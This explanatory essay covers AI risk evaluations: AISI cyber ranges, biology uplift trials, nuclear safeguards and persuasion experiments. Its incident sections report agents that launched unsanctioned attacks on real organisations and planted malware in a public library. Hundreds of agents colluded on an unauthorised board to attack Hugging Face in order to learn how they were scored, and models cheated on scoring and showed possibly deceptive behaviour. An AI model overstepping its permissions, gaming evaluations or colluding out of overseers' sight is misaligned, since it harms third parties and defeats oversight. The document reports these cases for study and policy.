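Passing a test generally proves more about a model's capabilities than failing one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively establishes that a model has the capability, although it may not carry over to other settings. That claim now needs a qualification, because in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes by exploiting a fault in the scoring has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one the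 testers wanted to measure, so somebody has to read the record of what it did.

### A 32-step attack

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

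AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from further along in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

Doubling the completion rate may take only a small improvement at each step. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3 per cent of the time will finish about 30 per cent of its attempts, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. At 98.4 per cent per step, it will finish about 60 per cent. This calculation is simplified, since a model can often retry a step in a real attempt, but it illustrates how a range can reveal a large difference between models that perform almost equally on isolated tasks.

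The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This range involves operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The earlier version had failed to finish it, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part.

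Neither range had active defenders or the defensive software that companies often use, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It could therefore try one easily detected method after another until something worked. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

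### How long a task a model can complete

Completion counts from different ranges are hard to compare, so AISI also measures progress by the length of task that models can complete. It assigns each of its isolated cyber tasks the time an expert would need, then uses a model's results to estimate the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes of expert time, on tasks that resemble AISI's.

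In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. METR's results for software tasks in general imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would take about 23 months to go from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced just over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

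The measure has some weaknesses. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks are long, and none is longer than 12 hours. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but allows up to 100 million on its ranges. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what they can do.

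Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. The best models were therefore too capable for this measure by spring 2026, and testers had to use harder ranges to assess later ones.

### A range with no planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the most important cyber result since October. Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones mainly because its builders followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and didn't plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

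| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | Small and hardened |
| Route to the goal | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Automated defences | None | Protective software on the computers |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| Results | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer checkpoint 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

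GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one that made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A small criminal group could easily afford either.

Nobody can be sure that a range with no planted route has a solution until someone finds one. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, its failures could have meant that the model was too weak or that the network was secure. The two newer models succeeded, which showed that the network could be breached and that GPT-5.6 Sol was too weak. To find routes AISI hadn't planted, the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

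Help Net Security lists caveats from AISI's technical report, including several test conditions that made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. No security team was watching. AISI had turned off one of Windows' own protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A fault in the range's router also let the models reach internal services directly, when they should have had to break into other computers first. The models started from what AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise", quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in.

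Other simplifications made the attack harder. The range had no real users for the models to trick into giving away a password, and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a real company. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Both points seem right, so the result is more worrying for a badly run company than for a bank with analysts on duty all night.

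The test's largest gap is the lack of a security team. Defenders would have had up to 15 hours to notice an attack of that length, and the test doesn't show how easy the models were to detect or whether they could have avoided detection if they had needed to. AISI plans a new version with better isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which would at least let it test breaking into the network separately from moving through it.

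Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found a smaller difference between two of the same models using different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate in Irregular's simulated attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

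The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Irregular's figures are still a useful check on Zero Energy. On a range with a single pass-or-fail goal, results will jump from no successes to success in every completed run once models improve enough to reach the goal, so the jump does not by itself show a new kind of model. On Irregular's tests, the newer model was about twice as good or better on most measures but still failed often.

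Results for the best models also help predict what attackers will soon be able to download. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Attackers could run those models without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, so a test with the safeguards off is a useful guide to what they could do in 2027.

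### Biology and chemistry: knowing and doing

Models did well on tests of biology knowledge long before they broke into hardened networks. In late 2025 AISI said that frontier models had far surpassed people with doctorates on its biology questions and were quickly catching up in chemistry. It is harder to find out whether models can also help with practical work.

Cyber attacks are easier to test than biological ones because a model carries them out through a computer, so a simulation can reproduce most of the work. In biology, someone has to handle the cells and liquids, and a beginner can ruin a sound procedure by contaminating a dish. To find out whether AI helps beginners with this work, researchers have to watch them try it in a laboratory.

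In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled recovering a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

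One reading is that AI gave novices no meaningful help with laboratory work, the part that matters most. The models of mid-2025 already did very well on biology questions, and AISI's earlier experiment found that access to models raised the odds of writing a feasible procedure 4.7-fold. If that advantage disappears in the laboratory, tests based on questions and written plans greatly overstate the danger from novices. A government that relied on those tests might restrict a useful model for little benefit.

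The other reading is that too few people finished for the completion rates to show much about whether AI helped participants make progress. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 participants with AI and 5 of 76 without, so one more finisher in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their range of uncertainty included no effect.

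The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, and the trial would probably have detected a very large effect. A modest effect on single steps is plausible, and it might matter to someone with some training who fails at only one or two steps, but the trial didn't test such people.

It also didn't test current models. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's judgement about well-resourced groups, so it doesn't contradict a trial of novices. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by October.

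Models' help with laboratory work may not have improved as fast as their hacking. Better advice doesn't give a beginner manual skill, and some novices in the trial may have struggled because they didn't know what to ask. Still, the 5.2 per cent isn't evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe. It would be sensible to repeat the trial with current models, include some participants with basic training, and record progress on each step as well as completion.

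General models could also help indirectly, by rebuilding specialised AI tools for biology whose makers may want to control who uses them. In October AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents can do this from limited information in published papers. If they can, keeping a tool private protects less than its makers expect. A trial limited to novices asking a chatbot for advice would not detect this risk.

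### Nuclear weapons and secret answers

Nuclear tests could in principle take the same four forms, but most people who build AI models aren't allowed to see the correct answers. American law restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it, even a private person who has never seen a secret document. A company that wrote its own realistic nuclear exam might therefore create material that its staff can't lawfully keep. Without an expert who knows the secret answer, the company also couldn't tell whether its model had produced a working idea or one that only sounds right.

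Government testers can use what they know without handing it over. Anthropic describes one such arrangement in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025). Its partner is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic gives the NNSA access to a model in a secure environment.
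2. Government specialists question the model and judge its answers against what they know.
3. The NNSA gives Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, at a level of secrecy that the company's engineers can work with.
4. Anthropic uses the list to build a filter and tests it on artificial conversations.

This way, the company learns what to look for but not how to build a weapon. In early tests, the filter correctly sorted 96 per cent of conversations. CAISI's 2026 agreements, which allow testing in classified settings, could make similar work possible with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

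Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) that it does not publish the results of the nuclear assessments. There is no public nuclear counterpart to AISI's ranges or to the trial by Hong and colleagues, so legislators have to trust the NNSA and Anthropic. Relying on them is easier to accept here than in cybersecurity, because publishing details could help a would-be nuclear state and because a bomb also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no model can supply. But nobody can tell from public evidence whether nuclear uplift has grown as models have improved.

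### Attacks that nobody requested

In the tests so far, the testers asked the models to attack. In July 2026, AISI accidentally got some evidence of models' propensity to attack without being asked.

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with several models. It had switched off some safeguards and given the agents access to the open internet, as a real attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes.

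The totals don't show that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as likely to attack strangers as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison would require the number of runs for each model, and a single run in which an agent has already gone wrong can produce several actions.

There is also a dispute about how much the behaviour reveals. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists some of the factors that AISI thought might have contributed, including the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. A defender of the models could argue that they acted on what they were given, which was a hacking task, internet access and no boundaries, but a human security tester in the same position would know not to attack people outside the exercise. Ordinary users also forget to list everything that an agent mustn't do, so a model that needs a complete list is unsafe in normal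 use. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also found signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", which missing instructions don't explain so easily.

AISI then studied the behaviour deliberately in a simulation, and announced on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with something the target relies on, such as software it installs, instead of attacking the target directly. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the tests.

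The simulation has clear advantages over the accident, because nobody outside could be harmed and testers could compare models under the same conditions. But a model may recognise a simulation and assume it is allowed to attack the targets, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. AISI has some reason to take this possibility seriously. In April it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a closed test environment, and the agent worked out AISI's name and inferred a human operator's identity despite countermeasures.

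Even so, 29.2 per cent is a high rate for behaviour nobody asked for. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically more restrained. It can't show how often the public version would behave this way on ordinary tasks with filters on.

### When the test does the damage

AISI's incident came less than two weeks after a much worse one. From 11 to 13 July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

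On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had put in a public software library ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

One explanation for such incidents is that testers had removed the safeguards from models that are good at hacking, then depended on instructions and network settings that were less reliable than they thought. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That explanation is less simple, and it fits AISI badly because AISI sells no models and the episode embarrassed it.

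Not all of the incidents required an agent to escape. In AISI's own incident, the agents used an internet connection that the testers had given them. AISI had published a benchmark in March that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. That is sensible to measure, but it wouldn't have prevented this incident. AISI's staff took three days to notice unusual data leaving their systems, on 28 July, and then opened an investigation within an hour.

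AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations but had resumed most of its testing by 1 October 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which it published that day, reports three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how AISI designs tests and their environments. Anthropic also temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

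*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the voluntary guidance that CISA and the NSA led in October as the US federal government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes during model tests. There is a good case for making containment compulsory even where testing is not, because the people harmed by a runaway test never agreed to take part.

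But containment makes tests less realistic. AISI originally allowed internet access because attackers have it. When it ran Zero Energy in November, it kept the internet off, so the models lacked tools and information that a criminal could look up, which may have lowered their scores. Testers can recover some of the realism by giving agents a saved copy of useful websites or a simulated internet, which takes more work but can't hurt anyone.

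Zero Energy also showed why the internet connection should stay off by default. Specialists had designed the range to be secure, but a router fault gave the models a path that AISI hadn't intended, and they used it. Because the network was isolated, the fault only gave them an easier start. A similar fault in the barrier between the models and the open internet might have led to another incident.

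## Testing for societal risks

Cyber and biological attacks have a beginning and an end, so testers can reproduce at least parts of them in a simulated network or a laboratory. Most societal harms build up over many interactions. In the year-long automated campaign to convince voters that their elections are fraudulent, for example, a single post does almost no damage. The total damage depends on how many people read the posts and on how well election officials, courts and newspapers respond. Voters may also lose trust for other reasons, such as a real counting error, so even a sharp fall in trust wouldn't show how much the model contributed. Testers also can't observe such a campaign before release, because the public doesn't have the model yet.

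Testers can still measure some parts of these harms on the model itself, such as how far one conversation with the model changes a person's opinion, how many of the model's claims are false, and which office tasks it can complete. Only data from society can show how many people have such conversations, whether employers cut jobs, and how institutions adapt.

### From democracy to percentage points

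"Harm to democratic decision-making" could mean that a model helps someone mislead voters about polling dates, flood a ministry with fake letters or change people's political opinions. Political persuasion is the easiest of these to test on volunteers.

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate the policy again. A control group also rates the policy twice but has no persuasive conversation, because people sometimes change their answers just from answering twice. If the first group's final ratings average 62 and the control group's average 50, the effect is 12 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 12 points, or one person in five could have moved by 60, so the result doesn't mean that 12 per cent of people changed sides.

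Asking people how persuasive a message seems is cheaper than measuring how much it changes their opinions, but the ratings rarely match the actual change, so they have poor construct validity. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed its o1 model as a "medium" persuasion risk.

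Even a properly measured change of opinion leaves out much of what worries governments:

- how many voters would have such a conversation outside a paid experiment
- how long the change lasts
- what happens when the other side also makes its case
- whether anyone votes differently

### AI against human persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, by researchers at AISI and several universities. The three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so a test in which people only read a model's text would understate the model's persuasive effect.

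The largest models were not always the most persuasive. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power makes it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

The team also used a second model to make a model small enough to run on a laptop more persuasive. The small model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched one of the GPT-4o versions. A law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation would not apply to the small model.

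Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Personal information about the participant added less than one point, which is surprising given how much public worry concerns messages tailored to each voter. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

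These experiments didn't compare models with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either a person or a model, without being told which.

For the human side, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, or worked as canvassers for a British fundraising company.

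| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points against the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but the improvement in the debaters' own performance was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

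The models seem to have won mainly by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing which partners had told them falsehoods.

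In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The set-up probably favoured the models. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, but here they had to type and could not paste in prepared text. A friend or a family doctor might also do better than any of these strangers. But automated accounts on social media also use text to reach people who don't know them, so the experiments resemble that threat fairly closely.

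### From opinions to votes

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 experiments that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore do best to reach people just before an election or repeatedly, although it isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Testers who have a model for 30 days can measure its immediate effect but not how much remains half a year later.

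Measuring people's opinions also doesn't show whether they will act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

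The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. The first experiment compared only 15 combinations and the second only eight, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But other evidence also suggests that the two effects differ. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The models changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed at first, and got signatures mostly from people who already sympathised. A test of opinion change could therefore miss a model that is good at getting existing supporters to act. Such a model might not be able to get them to vote, since voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

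Chen and colleagues also considered the cost of reaching voters. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots persuaded about as well as a video of a human advocate or real campaign advertisements. They estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Traditional methods were much easier to expand, though, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily get millions of people to chat with its software. The researchers concluded in May 2025 that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

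The Chen experiments may have underestimated what chatbots could do even then. The chatbots were told to listen, show understanding and build rapport. In the Hackenburg and colleagues experiments of the same year, a similar approach called "deep canvassing" worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The chatbots in the Chen experiments also typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, while the models that beat the debaters wrote about that many in a single reply. This is the familiar problem of weak elicitation, and the models are also now old.

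Better elicitation wouldn't solve the problem of exposure, however, because the effect of an equally persuasive model also depends on how many people use it. In an invented example, a country has 20 million voters, 1 per cent of them talk with a party's chatbot, and 2 per cent of those switch their vote from the rival party. Those 4,000 switches change the gap between the parties by 8,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points. If 20 per cent of voters talk with the chatbot instead, the gap changes by 0.8 points, which would decide some elections.

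Public exposure to AI on political topics has begun to grow. The AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

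Most political use is more mundane. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that information seeking, writing and document processing make up 89.5 per cent of users' political messages in real conversations. People often want help dealing with public institutions and their paperwork. That help could still influence them, because they may be less on guard when they ask for information than when they expect an argument.

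So far, the evidence on ordinary use is fairly reassuring. In trials by the AI Security Institute, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge almost exactly as much as people who used web search, though the Institute notes that other studies found otherwise. The result is consistent with the persuasion experiments, which instructed the models to persuade. Testers need both kinds of study, since the experiments measure a capability and the trials come closer to measuring a propensity.

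In the persuasion experiments, participants heard from only one side. If two parties used equally good chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. The companies that build the models could then have the advantage, because they can decide what positions a model will argue for.

### Dependence, jobs and shared failures

Surveys are the best available measure of how many people turn to AI for emotional support. In an AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people, whose sample matched the British census, 33 per cent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. These figures measure use, and a daily user isn't necessarily dependent on AI.

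Service outages offer some evidence of dependence because they take the product away from everyone at once. During an outage of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, posts in a forum for its users rose from about 33 an hour to more than 30 times that rate. Many of the people posting described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. People who post during an outage are probably the most attached, so the posts can't show how common dependence is.

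The *International AI Safety Report* presents evidence that some users develop "pathological" emotional dependence, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The news site Mugglehead reports that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users are unusually attached to it, or 150,000 in every 100 million. That figure comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT.

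A developer could test for emotional dependence before release by randomly assigning volunteers to use a model daily for some weeks, then taking it away and measuring their distress. The AI Security Institute already lists randomised trials of emotional dependence among its methods. A trial this short would probably miss an attachment that takes a year to form.

Effects on employment are harder to predict from a model's behaviour. A test may show that a model can prepare a company's accounts, but a firm whose accountants now work twice as fast could dismiss half of them or take on twice as many clients. Demand, wages and liability for mistakes affect that choice. The best measure compares changes in employment between occupations whose tasks AI can do and similar occupations whose tasks it can't. This requires data from after the model's release, and economists still have to separate the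 effect of AI from that of interest rates or a recession.

The AI Security Institute studies societal impacts closely tied to what models can do and deliberately leaves out diffuse economic effects. This focus makes sensible use of a testing institute's skills, but it means another part of government has to monitor the labour market.

Shared failure is the danger that many organisations will fail together because they rely on the same model. Suppose that ten banks each use a different model to approve payments, and each model wrongly blocks all payments on one day in 1,000. All ten would almost never fail on the same day by chance. If all ten use the same model with the same fault, they will fail together on one day in 1,000. A test at any single bank would give the same result in both cases, so a regulator also needs to know which banks use which models.

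The best available measure is an indirect one from the AI Security Institute, which examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI systems and financial tools. Among those published between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share let the AI carry out transactions instead of only reading data. This shows how much damage a faulty model could do before a person intervened. It doesn't show how many banks use these connections, or whether they rely on the same model. Financial regulators could collect that information by asking firms which models they rely on, then run an exercise in which one of those models stops working or starts making the same mistake everywhere.

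### Choosing a method

| Method | Usable before release? | Best at showing | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Yes | Whether the model causes a change | Exposure and slow effects |
| Simulation with AI "people" | Yes | Differences between many models, cheaply | How real people react |
| Structured expert judgement | Yes | Risks that have not yet produced data | Errors that all the experts share |
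| Analysis of real usage | Only for earlier models | What people do with a model | What the model does to them |
| Population survey | Only for earlier models | How common a use is | Cause and effect |
| Incident records | Only for earlier models | Harms that someone noticed | Gradual or unreported harm |

Shanghai AI Lab's simulations show the appeal of the cheaper methods. In each one, a model tried to persuade a second model, which played a voter and gave its opinion at the end. OpenAI's o4-mini always played the voter, so every persuader faced the same opponent. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time, but a successful model may only have found arguments that work on o4-mini. A developer could use simulations to choose the most persuasive of several versions of a model and then test that version on people.

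Analysis of real usage is based on what people actually do with models, but usually only the developer can see the conversations, so outside researchers have to rely on whatever the company shares. Open-weight models leave no central record, so a campaign that runs one on its own computers won't appear in any developer's figures.

Incident records need careful reading because they mostly reflect the news. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared risks that developers and researchers describe with 869 incidents from a public database. Researchers emphasised governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which account for fewer than 15 per cent of the incidents. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice, but a slow loss of trust is harder to report because it doesn't happen on a particular date. The low share of incidents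 therefore doesn't show that researchers worry about the wrong things.

The same comparison is also evidence against a purely technical view of safety. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both developers and researchers underrepresented. Rao and colleagues think they did so because these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

The severity of an incident is also hard to judge. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) notes that curators of the incident database often give the same event different severity ratings, and proposes ranking harms by severity without assigning exact values. This avoids false precision, but the ranked harms cannot be added up.

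Methods work best together. An experiment can estimate the effect of one conversation, usage data and surveys can estimate how many people have such conversations, and a follow-up survey can check how much of the effect remains.

Good experiments also produce sensitive data. AISI does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use a record of which conversations changed people's minds to train a more persuasive model. The 2025 team had used such records to make the small model more persuasive.

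### The Delphi study

Governments often have to ask experts about harms that have not happened yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see other people's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

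For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards at 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent for concentration of power and 13 per cent for false information. With pragmatic safeguards, their estimates were 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11 per cent each for concentration of power and for inequality and unemployment. The experts evidently regarded societal risks as more than a minor addition to the dangers that governments usually test for.

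The percentages are less reliable than the rough order. A loss of more than $100 billion and a toll of more than a million deaths both counted as catastrophic, although most people would consider the deaths far worse. The financial threshold is also quite low. If cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion a year, AI would cause $100 billion in losses over five years by raising that annual cost by only 4 per cent.

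The panel had biases. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. People who study a danger or volunteer for a survey about it may worry about it more than others. The panel was also 79 per cent European or North American by location. Forecasters in tournaments have given far lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but for much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

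Discussion between rounds can correct misunderstandings but can't supply missing evidence. The experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record. A government could reasonably use the survey to decide what to study next, but it would be a poor basis for blocking a particular model, because nobody asked the experts about specific models.

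### Whether to test what is hard to measure

One argument for limiting pre-release tests to severe, testable dangers is that testers have few staff and perhaps 30 days, so testing for persuasion leaves less time to test for pathogen risks. A released pathogen can kill people before anyone understands what happened, whereas a gradual harm gives institutions some time to notice and respond. Another argument is that a pre-release test is useful only if its result could change the release decision, and a vague finding about democracy or employment probably wouldn't.

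The opposing argument is that governments act on what they measure. Hacking skill can be scored clearly, so it attracts thresholds, budgets and safeguards. Because concentration of power has no score, readers can mistake its absence from a report for a finding that there is no problem. Gradual harm can also be hard to reverse. For example, a company that has replaced its trainees with AI for ten years can't suddenly hire the experienced staff those trainees would have become.

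The EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which shows that a societal risk isn't necessarily too vague to measure before release. Paying participants about £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid, would bring the cost of 2,000 half-hour sessions to about £12,000. A developer of frontier models can afford that and could get the results within a month.

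The same example also supports the worry about bias. The drafters specified the societal risk that is easiest to test by experiment and left unemployment, emotional dependence and shared failure out of the four. Even for manipulation, a developer could run a good experiment and learn little about elections, or mistake persuasion for manipulation. Someone persuaded by accurate facts has not suffered the same harm as someone who believed a lie, yet both raise the score by the same amount. The developer should therefore report how accurate the model's claims were as well as how much they changed people's minds.

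The experiment with the small model also strengthens the objection that manipulation isn't specific to the most capable models, and so isn't a systemic risk under EU law. The objection is weaker for the unrestricted models that beat the debaters, because nobody has shown that a small model can beat them too.

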